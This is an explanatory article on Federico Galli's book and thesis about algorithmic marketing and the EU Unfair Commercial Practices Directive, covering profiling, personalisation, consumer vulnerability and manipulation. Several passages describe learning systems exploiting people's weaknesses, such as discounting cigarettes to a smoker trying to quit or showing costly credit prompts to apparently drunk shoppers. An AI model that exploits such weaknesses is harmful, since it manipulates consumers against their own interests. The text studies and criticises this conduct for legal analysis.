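# Federico Galli's "Algorithmic Marketing and EU Law on Unfair Commercial Practices"

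## The book, the directive and the marketing practices it describes

*Algorithmic Marketing and EU Law on Unfair Commercial Practices* (Springer, 2022), by Federico Galli, is a 274-page legal monograph on how consumer protection is affected when firms run their marketing with machine learning, software that works out its own rules from data. Galli, a research fellow at the University of Bologna, asks whether existing EU law can cope, namely the 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD), which governs how traders in almost every line of business may behave towards consumers. Part one introduces the technology, part two describes the commercial practices that rely on it, and part three assesses those practices under the directive using two legal concepts, consumer vulnerability and manipulation.

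The book builds on Galli's doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Business and EU Law on Fair Trading*, which he wrote for a joint degree of the universities of Bologna and Luxembourg and defended on 28 May 2021. Hans-Wolfgang Micklitz, co-author of one of the main commentaries on the directive, chaired the defence committee. The book replaces the thesis's term "algorithmic business" with "algorithmic marketing". It also discusses vulnerability before manipulation, reversing the thesis's order, and has no separate chapter on human-like interaction. Its final chapter, "EU Law on Fair Trading 2.0: A New Hope", is new.

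In the thesis, Galli explains why a lawyer should study AI in one trade rather than AI in general. Autonomous weapons, trading software and advertising systems raise different problems depending on who uses them and for what, so Galli expects no single solution to "the AI challenge". Galli also predicts that there would be no Artificial Intelligence Act. The European Commission proposed one in April 2021, a month before Galli defended the thesis, and it became law in 2024. The argument for studying marketing separately still holds, because the AI Act leaves EU consumer law in force.

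### How the directive tests a commercial practice

The directive applies to any act, omission or communication by a trader that is directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product to consumers, from the first advertisement to what happens after the purchase. It is a measure of maximum harmonisation, so within its field member states may not give consumers less or more protection than it does. Galli traces this to the directive's purpose, which is to get traders selling and consumers buying across borders under one set of rules. The directive's idea of fairness is therefore economic, and a practice is unfair only if it affects, or is likely to affect, what people do as buyers. Other laws deal with taste, decency and public health.

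The directive's prohibitions come in three layers. Under the general clause in Article 5, a practice is unfair if it meets two conditions. It must fall short of professional diligence, meaning the skill and care that consumers can reasonably expect from a trader in line with honest market practice and good faith. It must also materially distort, or be likely to materially distort, the economic behaviour of the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. For some groups that the directive regards as vulnerable, the benchmark is the average member of the group.

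Articles 6 to 9 deal with misleading and aggressive practices. A practice is misleading if it contains false information, if its overall presentation deceives even though every fact is correct, or if it leaves out material information the consumer needs. A practice is aggressive if the trader significantly impairs the consumer's freedom of choice through harassment, coercion or undue influence, which is pressure from a position of power. Article 9 lists factors for judging whether a practice is aggressive, such as its timing and the use of abusive language. In every case, the practice must also be likely to lead the consumer to make a transactional decision, such as whether to buy and on what terms, that they would not otherwise have made. Annex I blacklists practices that are unfair in all circumstances. It had thirty-one entries in 2005, and a 2019 amending directive added some for online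 trade.

A court or consumer authority applies these provisions in the reverse of their printed order. It starts with the blacklist in Annex I, where it needs no evidence of an effect on consumers. If the practice is not listed, it turns to the rules on misleading and aggressive conduct, where it has to assess the likely effect but need not separately show a lack of diligence. It applies the general clause last, to practices the other rules do not cover. In two judgments, *Mediaprint* and *Köck*, the EU Court of Justice confirmed that authorities must assess the individual case before prohibiting a practice that is not on the blacklist.

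The order matters for new marketing techniques. A trader who falsely claims that an offer is about to expire commits a blacklisted practice, and an authority has to prove little else. A discount that software shows to someone at the hour when they tend to give in is not on the blacklist, so an authority has to argue about its effect and perhaps about diligence as well. Galli, following Micklitz, finds that the diligence requirement has almost no content. The Commission dropped its early plan for EU-wide guidance on honest market practice, and the directive gives consumer associations no formal part in writing codes of conduct. A hard case therefore depends almost entirely on whether the practice distorts behaviour.

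### Old words, new conditions

To describe how the directive relates to the new practices, Galli borrows a distinction from the legal scholar Roger Brownsword. *Descriptive disconnection* occurs when a law's wording no longer matches what people do with a technology. *Normative disconnection* occurs when the wording may still match, but the technology casts doubt on the compromise between values that the rules are based on, or raises questions of principle that the rules never settled.

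Galli finds no descriptive disconnection, because the directive's definition of a commercial practice mentions no particular medium. When the Commission proposed the directive in 2003, it argued that a broad general clause would let the law adapt to changing technology, and in its 2016 guidance it called the rules technology-neutral. The rules therefore cover automated auctions for advertising space just as they cover leaflets.

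Galli's main criticism of the directive is normative. The directive dates from the first half of the 2000s and completes a development that began in the 1980s. It relies above all on information, assuming that if traders tell the truth and leave out nothing material, consumers can choose well and their choices will reward honest firms. Since then, firms have digitised their dealings with customers, recorded customers' behaviour in bulk and automated decisions based on those records. Galli argues that this has shifted power from consumers to firms. Accurate product information is of limited help to consumers if the seller knows their habits in detail and can adapt the shop to each of them.

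This charge depends on facts about marketing. As far as possible, Galli took these facts from what marketers themselves wrote in industry reports, company websites and trade blogs, and checked them against academic work. He admits in the thesis that hype about AI makes it hard to see what firms really do.

### Data-driven surveillance

Algorithmic marketing relies on consumer data, and in the book's third chapter Galli sorts the sources of that data roughly by how much the consumer notices. People supply some data themselves when they register, pay or post a review. Far more comes from their devices, including pages viewed, time since the last visit, scrolling speed, mouse movements and periods of inactivity. Cookies and tracking pixels pass these records to companies other than the site's owner. Marketers also collect public social media posts, buy data from other firms or trade for it,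 and use cameras and radio tags to track customers through physical shops. Galli cites a 2020 Norwegian Consumer Council report which found that ten common apps sent data to at least 135 third parties in advertising and marketing.

Profiling makes these records useful to marketers in two steps. A learning algorithm first searches many people's data for patterns. The firm then applies the patterns to one person to infer what that person never disclosed. Galli gives the hypothetical example of Anna, an eighteen-year-old who lives in the suburbs of Milan and has told a company nothing about music. If the company's data link young women in that area with punk, the system classifies her as someone who may like punk, and she can start to receive offers on that basis.

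Marketers use the same techniques to divide consumers into segments. Older market research sorted people into categories fixed in advance, such as ages 18 to 25. Clustering algorithms find groups without predefined categories, and may produce one such as mothers of two who were born in August and listen to Iron Maiden. Galli remarks that any variable can end up in a spurious correlation, but this matters little to a marketer if the group responds to the campaign. Advertisers without their own data can rent a platform's segments. Galli's table of Facebook's targeting options, drawn from the company's 2020 documentation, includes people who had recently moved, were newly engaged or had an anniversary within thirty days.

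Scores are predictions about the consumer's worth to the firm. A lead score estimates how likely someone is to respond to an offer. Customer lifetime value estimates the total profit the firm can expect from the relationship. A churn score identifies people who seem about to leave for a competitor, so the firm can tempt them with an offer first.

Consumers see almost none of this directly. They receive a privacy notice, which few people understand, and later an advertisement or an offer that does not explain the inference behind it. The directive's assumption that the important gap in knowledge concerns the product fits poorly with Galli's account, in which the gap concerns the buyer.

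### Predictive personalisation

Firms use these profiles to decide what each person sees. The thesis describes three ways they do this. The first is programmatic advertising, the automated buying and placing of advertisements. When someone opens a web page, the site offers its empty advertising space in an auction that finishes while the page loads. Each advertiser's software uses data about the visitor to predict how likely they are to click or buy. If a click is worth 50 cents to the advertiser and its predicted probability is 2%, the space is worth one cent, and the software can bid accordingly.

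Software can also assemble the advertisement itself. To promote the video game *Madden NFL 15*, EA Sports and Google ran mobile advertisements that combined different text, images and backgrounds to match play as it happened. Galli also mentions a copywriting tool from Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, that could produce 20,000 lines of advertising text per second. Such systems publish many variants, record the response to each and adjust the next round.

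Recommendation systems choose products, songs or films for users. Content-based systems match the features of an item to the features of the user. Staff at the music service Pandora labelled each song with more than 400 attributes, and when a listener picks a station, the system adds songs with matching attributes to the playlist. Collaborative filtering, which needs no description of the items, uses a large table with a row for each consumer and a column for each item. Most cells are blank because nobody has tried more than a tiny part of the stock. The system estimates the blanks from the behaviour of people with similar rows, so each person's recommendations change as other people's behaviour changes.

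Adaptive websites extend the method to the whole page. Layout, images, pop-ups and the order of products can vary from visitor to visitor. Firms find out what works by A/B testing, showing different versions to different people and comparing the results. A more continuous method, the contextual multi-armed bandit, keeps trying versions on different kinds of visitor and sends more of the traffic to whichever does best for each kind. Visitors cannot easily tell that other people see a different page.

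Marketers defend these practices as "relevance", since people with three children see advertisements for minivans instead of sports cars. Galli accepts that filtering saves time and can relieve people of too much choice. The objection is that the systems maximise value to the business. As the thesis describes it, a system works out the probability of each outcome of each possible action and picks the action with the highest expected value for the firm. In symbols, it chooses the action *a* that maximises the sum of *P*(*o* | *a*, *x*) × *V*(*o*), where *x* is the data on the consumer, *o* is an outcome such as a click, a sale or an hour of viewing, and *V* is the value of that outcome to the firm. The formula has no term for the consumer's interest, which counts only when it coincides with an outcome the firm values.

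The thesis gives the example of Alice, who is trying to give up smoking but whose browsing history is full of tobacco. A system that learns from that history may show her a discount on cigarettes because she is likely to take it, even if no one designed the system to exploit her. Alice wants a cigarette, but she also wants not to want one, which philosophers call a second-order preference. If she buys the cigarettes, the system records a success, and the click data look the same as for a purchase she would still stand by the next day.

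In *Commercial manipulation in the time of AI*, a blog post from the doctoral years, Galli argues more sharply that automated experimentation, rather than personalisation as such, changes the nature of marketing. Sellers have always tried to know their customers, and knowing them better is only a difference of scale. In reinforcement learning, however, a program tries an action, receives a reward if it works and adjusts its next move, so a seller can keep varying an advertisement until the person clicks. On Galli's account, the motto changes from "Know Your Customer" to "Make Them Click", and the firm now engineers preferences instead of discovering them. This last claim does not follow from the experiments. They can establish that one version of an advertisement causes more clicks than another without showing that the system has changed what anybody wants, and the best version may still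 fail with nearly everyone who sees it.

### Empathic connection

Marketers also try to appeal to consumers' moods and character. The thesis distinguishes psychological profiling, which estimates a person's traits, from sentiment analysis, which classifies the attitude in reviews and posts, and from emotion analytics, which infers passing feelings from signals such as the face or voice. The inputs are mostly unstructured data (text, images and sound). In the book's chapter on surveillance, Galli includes facial cues among these inputs and describes how image-recognition software analyses footage from shop cameras to learn about shoppers' behaviour. Such software can plot a feeling on two axes, pleasantness and intensity, and a firm can then choose an appeal to match.

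The consumer receives a message in a certain tone or at a certain moment. Some companies sell "persuasion profiling", which tests whether a given shopper responds better to scarcity, expert opinion or other customers' behaviour, and uses the more effective argument again on the next visit. Galli sees in these techniques an unprecedented ability to study the consumer's mind and target emotions in real time. His claim describes what the techniques are meant to do as much as what they achieve. Psychologists dispute how reliably anyone can read a feeling from a facial expression, and the results on a vendor's dashboard do not settle the dispute. A system can still be commercially useful if its guesses are only somewhat better than chance, and a wrong guess about someone's state of mind can also do harm.

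### Chatbots and voice assistants

Here the input is what people type or say, along with their household routines. The system interprets the words, composes a reply and may answer a request with a product. It has a name, a manner and often a voice. Galli argues that people help create this character by projecting a personality onto the system, and that the character hides the corporate computing network behind the device. Users feel in command because they give the orders. On chatbots, Galli cites a 2019 recommendation by the Commission's expert group on AI that the EU check whether existing law could deal with systems that mislead people about their purpose and capacity.

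Voice assistants also bring marketing into the home. Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft insist that their devices record only after a wake word, but the thesis reports at least one case in which a faulty device recorded all the time and sent the recordings to Google's servers. Galli thinks the problem goes beyond data protection. People could refuse earlier forms of marketing by leaving the door shut, hanging up on a telephone seller or turning down the sound during commercials. Refusing is harder when the speaker, the lock and the lights all belong to a commercial network. Galli draws on the philosopher Anita Allen's notion of physical privacy, the ability to seclude oneself, which a person can lose even if every company handles the data lawfully.

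People choose to install these devices, and Galli grants that they have real uses, such as in health and saving energy. The complaint is that buyers cannot have those uses without accepting the commercial access that comes with them. The directive may not be the right law to deal with this, because it protects economic decisions and does little to protect peace and quiet at home.

### How well does it work?

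If algorithmic marketing hardly changes what people buy, the normative criticism of the directive is much weaker. Galli acknowledges that much of what can be said about firms exploiting sensitive data to trick particular consumers is "still anecdotal". The most directly relevant evidence concerns commercial outcomes, such as purchases or subscriptions. Experiments on political messages measure opinions or votes, and a technique that influences those may not affect what people buy.

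Industry figures are the weakest evidence. In 2019 the consultancy McKinsey forecast that AI-driven personalisation would raise revenue by 5 to 15% and make marketing spending 10 to 30% more efficient. The forecasts come from a firm that advises on such projects. Even if they are right, they would not show manipulation, because a company also earns more when it merely finds the people who would have liked its product anyway.

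In a more relevant experiment, the legal scholars Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz offered participants a service that protects against identity theft. Some saw a neutral version of the offer, and others saw versions that were deceptive and manipulative to varying degrees. About four times as many people accepted the most aggressive version as the neutral one, but Galli reports that participants overwhelmingly said they had felt free to refuse, even in the most aggressive condition. This strongly supports one part of the argument, that the design of a screen can change people's decisions without making them feel pushed. The experiment does not test personalisation, because the versions differed in how much they pressured people, not in how well they fitted each individual.

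Two further studies in the thesis concern targeted and algorithmic content. Brahim Zarouali and colleagues found that adolescents who thought they had more control over the advertising aimed at them also found it more persuasive, which suggests that privacy settings can help the advertiser. Sachin Banker and Salil Khetani found in several experiments that people relied on recommendation systems so heavily that they chose inferior products. The effect was greater for specialised medical products and in finance, where buyers find quality hard to judge. This is a measurable loss to consumers, but it comes from trust in the recommender, so a bad recommendation given to everybody could cause it too.

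None of these three studies isolated the effect of tailoring. Doing so would require making the same offer to two groups, fitting the message to each person's profile in only one group, and comparing purchases. All three studies also predate chatbots built on large language models. They provide stronger evidence against manipulative design and misplaced trust than against personalisation itself.

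## Which consumer the law should have in mind

Whether a practice distorts behaviour depends partly on whose behaviour an authority considers. The directive provides three benchmarks, but Galli argues that none suits marketing that adapts to each customer. Galli describes vulnerability as the "conceptual benchmark" for protecting consumers from unfair algorithmic practices in the book's abstract, which the bookseller Wildy reprints, and gives the reasoning in chapter 9 of the thesis.

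### The directive's three benchmarks

The default is the average consumer, who is well-informed and circumspect. The Court of Justice set this standard in 1998 in *Gut Springenheide* (C-210/96), a German dispute over a claim on egg packaging. It told the national court to ask what the claim would lead such a person to expect. Recital 18 of the directive adopts the standard and adds that social, cultural and linguistic factors count. The test is not statistical, so a judge can apply it without a survey. The common market needed a single standard, and the Court chose one that demands more of consumers than some national laws had. German courts were known for protecting gullible readers, and Scandinavian law assumed that people only glance at advertisements.

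Under Article 5(2), when a trader directs a practice at a particular group, the authority considers the average member of that group. It would judge an advertisement for professional camera lenses, for example, by what photographers understand. Galli notes that the directive leaves open whether this average member must also be well informed and circumspect.

Article 5(3) covers people who are particularly vulnerable to a practice or product because of mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity. They must form a clearly identifiable group whose vulnerability the trader could reasonably have foreseen, and the practice must be likely to distort only that group's behaviour. If these conditions hold, the authority judges the practice from the perspective of the group's average member. Galli attributes the provision mainly to the Nordic countries, which objected during the negotiations to using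 the average consumer as the sole benchmark.

Nearly every condition in Article 5(3) causes problems of interpretation. The text does not specify to whom the group must be identifiable, or what happens if a practice aimed at elderly people also misleads some younger ones. Credulity, unlike infirmity and age, does not point to a recognisable group. The Dutch legal scholar Bram Duivenvoorde reads it as covering anyone who is especially open to a given practice for whatever reason, which could be any consumer. When Galli wrote the thesis, no national court had yet asked the Court of Justice to interpret the paragraph. Even when Article 5(3) applies, it only changes the viewpoint from which an authority assesses the practice. Helberger, Sax and colleagues (2022) point out in *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy* that targeting vulnerable people is not in itself unfair under the directive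 and gives the trader no extra duties.

### Galli's objections

Galli's first objection to the average-consumer standard is based on behavioural research. People skip information or pick out whatever confirms what they already believe, and they give more weight to quick rewards than to later drawbacks. The case law, however, describes an average consumer who reads the small print and distrusts attractive packaging. Rossella Incardona and Cristina Poncibò concluded in 2007 that courts should apply the standard more flexibly or abandon it.

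Defenders of the standard can reply that it sets how much care the law expects of people in return for leaving traders some freedom, so psychological evidence about how people actually behave cannot refute it. Galli accepts that the standard is normative but, following the legal scholar Florian Möslein, argues that it also rests on assumptions about real behaviour. If consumers cannot make the informed choices on which the directive relies, the expectation no longer serves the purpose that justified it.

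The second objection is that the average consumer is a sensible standard for a poster that everybody sees, but not for personalised marketing. Software that chooses a message for one person at one moment can aim at the most susceptible people when they are most susceptible, and an average hides those cases. Strycharz and Duivenvoorde (2021), in *The exploitation of vulnerability through personalised marketing communication*, cite the Court's *UPC* judgment (C-388/13) for the point that a communication to a single consumer can be a commercial practice. The directive therefore covers personalised messages, but the test is how an average consumer would react, not how the recipient would.

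Galli's last objection is that vulnerability is not a fixed property of a few groups. A list of weak groups can stigmatise people who do not see themselves as weak, and it misses people whose circumstances make them vulnerable only temporarily. A 2016 study for the European Commission had already moved away from the directive's list, describing consumers as vulnerable because of their characteristics, behaviour, personal situation or market environment. Galli starts from the study's categories and adds what is specific to algorithmic marketing.

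### Where vulnerability comes from

Personal characteristics can still make a consumer vulnerable. Galli discusses teenagers, whom advertisers reach through games and video clips, and older people, who tend to compare fewer offers and switch brands less often. Researchers at Microsoft found that they could predict major depression from behaviour on Twitter, so a trader may be able to infer a mental illness that the customer has told nobody about. Galli also cites Suraj Commuri and Ahmet Ekici, who treat vulnerability as the sum of a component shared by a class of people and one that varies with a person's state.

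Clustering produces a new kind of group, such as overweight men of certain ages who smoke and drive used cars. The members do not know they belong to a group, and society does not treat them as one. Their membership can change whenever their online behaviour does. The requirement of a clearly identifiable group is poorly suited to these segments, because the trader whose conduct is in question may be the only party able to identify them.

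Cognitive and emotional susceptibility extends the problem to nearly everyone. Most people anchor on the first price they see, feel losses more strongly than gains, and ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it. Galli thinks some people are more exposed than others, though. Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar who helped to popularise "nudging", would recognise the trick if an advertisement told him that everybody else was buying a product, while someone with less education might follow the crowd. The complaint about emotion is that consumer law mostly checks claims that can be true or false, although images, music and a friendly synthetic voice also persuade. Strycharz and Duivenvoorde give the example of a marketing firm that found in 2013 that women felt less attractive on Mondays, especially in the morning, and recommended advertising beauty products to them then.

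The next source is a lack of privacy, which Galli treats as indirect. The argument comes from the American law professor Ryan Calo, who sees privacy as a way of hiding a weakness from people who could use it. Losing privacy lets a firm discover when and how a person is suggestible, though it does not make the person so. In Crea and De Franceschi's essay collection *The New Shapes of Digital Vulnerability in European Private Law* (2024), Irina Domurath takes the philosophical case further by proposing to treat privacy as the foundation of any human action, including consumer choice. On that view, surveillance damages choice even if no trader ever exploits the data.

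Finally, Galli argues that the marketing practices themselves produce vulnerability. Besides locating weaknesses that people already have, continuous experiments can put them in new situations and find the ones in which they give in. The longer someone uses a service, the more the system learns, which is one reason Galli distrusts firms' efforts to keep users "engaged". Calo describes the logical end point as making every consumer as vulnerable as possible at the moment of purchase.

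This is the most original of the four sources and the least well proven. The evidence for it concerns how firms design their systems and what they try to maximise, and no experiment in the thesis measures how often those systems create a weakness. Their capacity to create one may still be enough for a legal duty, since the directive does not require that a consumer has already been harmed.

### All consumers, in different degrees

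Galli concludes that vulnerability in algorithmic markets is structural, because the trader holds the data and controls the interface. Every consumer is therefore potentially vulnerable, though not equally or all the time, since characteristics, mood and circumstances affect how exposed a consumer is and when that exposure matters. The legal question becomes when a trader uses technology to exploit a vulnerability, rather than who is vulnerable. Galli considers Article 5(3) the wrong tool for answering it.

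A hypothetical case shows the difference. Clara is a 34-year-old engineer in good health. A shopping app infers from her phone use how long she sleeps, and its data show that she buys cosmetics on Monday mornings after a short night. On one such morning, it offers her a twelve-month beauty subscription and states the price and terms correctly.

Under the default test, an authority asks how a reasonably observant person would respond to the offer. That person would see the price and the twelve months and could close the app, so the practice probably passes. If the trader aimed the campaign at women in their thirties who buy cosmetics, Article 5(2) makes the average member of that group the test, but she would also see the price. Clara does not fit Article 5(3) either. She is neither infirm nor of a vulnerable age, and it is hard to call "people who slept badly and tend to buy on Mondays" a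 clearly identifiable group. Article 5(3) also requires that the trader could reasonably have foreseen the consumer's vulnerability. This condition usually protects traders, but it would be easy to meet here because the app's own software predicted Clara's weakness.

Galli would begin with the relationship between Clara and the trader. The app had inferred, without her knowledge, when her resistance was low, and it timed the offer accordingly. She was vulnerable to this trader at ten past seven, whatever group she belongs to. An authority would still have to decide whether the timing materially distorted her decision before it could find the offer unfair. But the timing and the inference would be central to the case, whereas they hardly count under the three existing tests.

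### The parallel work of Natali Helberger and colleagues

Helberger, a professor of information law in Amsterdam, and several co-authors have developed the best-known version of digital vulnerability. In their 2022 article, they describe it as architectural, relational and data-driven. It is architectural because traders can adjust the digital environment in which people make choices, and relational because it depends on a person's position in relation to other actors as well as on personal traits. It is data-driven because traders can use data to learn from each encounter and adapt the next one.

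Helberger and colleagues explain more precisely than Galli what "universal" means. They borrow a distinction from the philosopher Catriona Mackenzie and others between dispositional vulnerability, which has yet to materialise, and occurrent vulnerability, which someone actually experiences. A firm that holds a persuasion profile of a customer makes that customer dispositionally vulnerable even if it never uses the profile. Everyone is dispositionally vulnerable to some extent, but a technically skilled user runs less risk than a naive one, and one person may be swayed by news of what friends have bought, another by a prominent button. Galli makes a similar point about circumstances that have not yet turned into actual vulnerabilities, but doesn't use these terms. Helberger and colleagues also draw a stronger legal conclusion than he does, that using digital technology to make consumers vulnerable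 is the epitome of an unfair digital practice.

The two texts overlap in wording as well as in ideas, and several sentences are nearly identical. Both define vulnerability in digital markets as the power of commercial actors to affect a consumer's decisions, desires and behaviour in ways the consumer does not condone and cannot prevent. The group published the concept first, in *EU Consumer Protection 2.0* (Helberger, Lynskey and colleagues, 2021), a study for the European consumer organisation BEUC that appeared on 5 March 2021, almost three months before Galli's defence. According to *Digital fairness for consumers*, a later study for BEUC, the 2021 report already proposed rethinking consumer law in light of "structural, architectural and universal vulnerability". The journal received the group's article in July 2021, after the defence.

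These dates make it more likely that Galli drew on the group than the reverse, but they do not show who first wrote the shared sentences. The notes to Galli's chapter do not cite the group's report. Micklitz, who chaired Galli's defence committee, co-wrote both the report and the article, so either side could have seen the other's drafts. Both accounts also draw on earlier work by Calo and by the legal theorist Martha Fineman, who argues that vulnerability is an inescapable part of having a body.

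### If everyone is vulnerable

Critics of Fineman had already identified the main difficulty. The political theorist Alyson Cole argues that a concept broad enough to include everyone obscures the needs of particular groups and makes systemic inequality harder to challenge. The consumer lawyer Norbert Reich wanted to distinguish vulnerability from consumers' general weakness relative to traders, which consumer law has recognised for decades. If Reich is right, "digital vulnerability" may just rename that weakness, and children and people with dementia could lose their special status while other consumers gain little.

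Infantino and Crea (2025), in *Digital Vulnerability for All*, propose two levels of protection. The law would presume that everybody is vulnerable online, and that people in groups that already face discrimination are more vulnerable still. There is a precedent in Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, which in 2019 required its members to recognise the structural vulnerability of all consumers and in 2021 added measures for "hyper-vulnerable" ones. The proposal largely answers Cole, provided that the second level brings real additional duties.

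Another objection is that vulnerability varies too much between people for traders to know in advance what the law requires of them. Infantino and Crea reply that a universal presumption treats everyone alike and spares courts from examining each person. Yet they allow either side to rebut the presumption, and courts would then have to examine the individual after all. They would also expect large platforms to identify their most vulnerable users and protect them better. A platform can hardly do so without more profiling, which on Galli's account helps make people vulnerable. A duty not to exploit certain kinds of data or certain moments avoids this problem, because a trader can comply without knowing who is vulnerable.

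The charge of paternalism is that the law would treat competent adults as helpless. Infantino and Crea respond that all consumer law is paternalistic to some extent, which concedes most of the point. Galli gives a better answer in the thesis's chapter on manipulation, arguing that EU law limits traders' freedom so that consumers can exercise theirs, and that stopping a trader from interfering with a decision differs from making the decision for the consumer. This works as a defence of rules against hidden or exploitative influence, but less well for a rule that would also stop people from receiving tailored offers they understand and want.

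### How far the law has moved

In *Teekanne* (C-195/14), a 2015 food-labelling case, the Court first took some account of how consumers actually behave. The box of a fruit tea showed raspberries and vanilla flowers, but the tea contained neither, nor any flavouring made from them. The list of ingredients was correct, which would probably have protected the seller under the older approach, because it assumed that a careful shopper reads the list. The Court held that a correct list may not dispel the false impression that the rest of the packaging creates.

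The Commission went further in its December 2021 guidance on the directive. It reads Article 5(3) as covering vulnerability that depends on context, beyond the characteristics the paragraph lists, and considers the problem especially acute online, where traders collect data on people's preferences, psychological profile and mood. It also accepts that, for highly personalised practices, an authority may set the benchmark from the perspective of the one person targeted. This almost entirely meets Galli's second objection, because an authority could assess the offer to Clara from her own perspective. But the guidance does not bind courts, and a benchmark of one person is hard to reconcile with the text of Article 5, which refers to average consumers and groups.

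On 14 November 2024 the Court of Justice addressed cognitive bias under the directive itself, in *Compass Banca* (C-646/22). The Italian competition authority had penalised a bank for offering personal loans together with unrelated insurance policies. Italy's Council of State asked whether the average consumer was still the rational actor of classical economics. The Court kept the established definition but held that it allows for constraints, such as cognitive biases, that may impair a person's decisions. It also held that the combined offer is not unfair in all circumstances. An authority must show that the practice, in its particular setting, could materially distort the behaviour of a reasonably informed and observant person.

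Infantino and Crea count *Compass Banca* among the rulings that show the growing importance of digital vulnerability. That reads a lot into a case about loans and insurance, in which nobody had tailored an offer to a psychological profile. The judgment helps with Galli's first objection, since an authority can now rely on evidence of bias without contradicting the definition of the average consumer. But it keeps that definition and does not adopt universal vulnerability. In its 2024 review of consumer law, the Commission acknowledged that the provisions on the average and the vulnerable consumer might need to be clarified or amended to work online. Consumer organisations did not think the judgment was enough, and BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) still asked legislators to update the definition of the average consumer.

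## When personalised persuasion becomes unfair manipulation

After choosing a benchmark consumer, an authority must still decide which kinds of influence on that consumer are unfair. All advertising tries to change what people buy, and the directive allows most of it. Galli discusses the boundary in chapter 8 of the thesis using the term "manipulation", which does not appear in the directive. Sax's encyclopedia entry *Manipulation* describes the law on the subject as a patchwork of newer acts that use the word and older consumer law that does not.

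### What manipulation means

Galli considers several definitions of manipulation. For Cass Sunstein, an action is manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Manipulation is therefore a matter of degree. Subliminal advertising bypasses deliberation altogether, while a slanted presentation of a choice only biases it. Reminders and factual disclosures are not manipulative, because they help people deliberate.

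Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum emphasise that manipulation is hidden. On their account, persuasion offers reasons, coercion removes acceptable options and deception creates a false belief. Manipulation exploits a person's weakness without their noticing, and it can work even if all their beliefs are true. A large, truthful countdown clock on a checkout page might count as manipulation on Sunstein's account, because it hurries people, but hardly on Susser and colleagues' account, because nothing about it is hidden.

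Tal Zarsky accepts Sunstein's definition and explains why digital manipulation deserves special concern. Marketers can tailor an approach to each person using data they collected earlier, and keep adjusting it as the person responds. They use analytics to learn which forms of persuasion work over time, and the person usually doesn't know this is happening.

In *AI and consumer manipulation* (2020), an article from his doctoral years, Galli adopts Sunstein's definition of manipulation. He also follows Sunstein in arguing that manipulation becomes more blameworthy as the manipulator's motive becomes more self-serving and as the attempt to bypass deliberation becomes more successful. A firm has a self-serving motive if its system could serve either the firm's interest or the consumer's and serves the firm's, for example by recommending a paid video over a free one because the paid one brings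 in more revenue.

Galli assumes that EU consumer law already contains its own concept of manipulation, as an unfair distortion of consumers' economic behaviour. He bases this on Micklitz and Guido Comparato's idea of "regulated autonomy". In classical contract law, people are free to pursue their interests by making contracts and equally free to refuse them, but one person's pursuit of a contract can threaten another's freedom to refuse. EU law protects both freedoms but shapes them to serve the internal market, so traders must preserve consumers' ability to choose, but only in their decisions as buyers.

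This spares Galli from settling the philosophical dispute. But if manipulation means whatever the directive forbids, then the directive forbids all manipulation by definition, so Galli needs an independent standard to argue that the law misses some of it. In practice he uses the ability to make a free and informed choice, which is what the philosophers were trying to define.

### The material distortion test

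Under Article 2(e), a trader materially distorts a consumer's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, which leads them to make a transactional decision they would not otherwise have made. Galli finds that almost every part of this definition causes problems when marketing is personalised.

The Court of Justice reads "transactional decision" broadly. In *Trento Sviluppo* (C-281/12), it held that the term includes the decision to enter a shop, and the Commission's 2016 guidance added clicking through a website as a result of a commercial offer. Galli doubts whether this covers a click on a sponsored article that only makes the reader aware of a brand. He thinks it would strain the wording to argue that the click takes the reader from a newspaper's site into a web shop, like someone walking in from the street. Recommendations and adaptive pages are even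 harder cases, because they may keep a customer browsing without prompting any particular purchase.

The Commission's 2021 guidance has since taken the wider view, treating continuing to scroll through a feed as a transactional decision. In *Addictive Design as an Unfair Commercial Practice*, Esposito and Ferreira go further, arguing that EU law already prohibits interfaces that use data analytics and behavioural traits to keep people on a service for longer. If they are right, the definition of a transactional decision is a smaller obstacle than Galli feared.

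Causation is harder to establish. Galli gives the example of Jane, who buys garden plants. A system has found that keen gardeners tend to buy beauty products on Friday afternoons, so it shows her an advertisement for an organic cosmetic, and she spends 20 euros on it. If she would have bought it anyway, the advertisement did not distort her decision, but a judge has no obvious way of finding out. Galli thinks the question is easier to answer for an ardent Catholic who sees an appeal for donations to the Church, since she was probably already inclined to give. It is harder for students who see an advertisement for an online counselling course after a system links them with depression.

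Most successful advertising leads to purchases that would not have happened without it, so asking whether Jane would have bought the product anyway cannot separate manipulation from ordinary persuasion. The directive also requires that the practice impair her ability to decide, and nothing in the example does so. Unless the choice of Friday afternoon weakened her judgement, the advertisement is probably lawful even if it caused the purchase.

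A practice need only be likely to distort consumers' decisions, which should favour consumers. But Galli points out that personalisation works through probabilities, so nearly every such system has some potential to distort. Traders' records could help, because A/B test results give an authority better evidence of a likely effect than it could ever get for a poster. But they would not show whether a feature impaired anyone's ability to decide or was simply attractive.

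The distortion must also be material, and it is unclear whether a 20-euro purchase meets that requirement. Recital 6 of the directive excludes negligible effects and accepts common techniques such as product placement and incentives, as long as consumers can still make an informed decision. According to Galli, most scholars think the requirement is meant to exclude conduct that does not harm competition overall. If they are right, small effects on individuals could escape the law even if together they influence purchases more than mass advertising does. BEUC cites a 2024 Commission estimate that unfair online practices cost consumers at least 7.9 billion euros a year. The figure shows that losses can add up, but not how much personalisation contributes, because it covers unfair online practices of every kind.

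Galli concludes that the test is "mostly meaningless" for algorithmic marketing because it assumes that a consumer starts with settled preferences and a trader diverts her from them. With personalisation, the system estimates what she might want and then selects the options she sees, so there is no uninfluenced choice to compare hers with. Galli's concern is whether the preference the system assigned to her is really hers, which only she can tell.

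The conclusion is too sweeping, because the test is a poor fit only for systems that create a preference, not for those that anticipate one. If the system only guessed correctly that Jane would like the cosmetic, it caused no distortion, so her case doesn't show a gap in the law.

### Manipulation that nobody intended

The definition of material distortion refers to using a practice "to" impair the consumer's ability to decide, which could mean that the trader must intend the effect. Galli shows why this matters with an example from the American law professor Lauren Willis. A company sets its checkout software to maximise sales on credit. Customers with a certain typing pattern, which happens to be typical of drunk people, take out more of the costly credit if a button slides down the screen at a certain speed. The software learns that customers with this typing pattern respond to the moving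 button, so it starts showing it to them.

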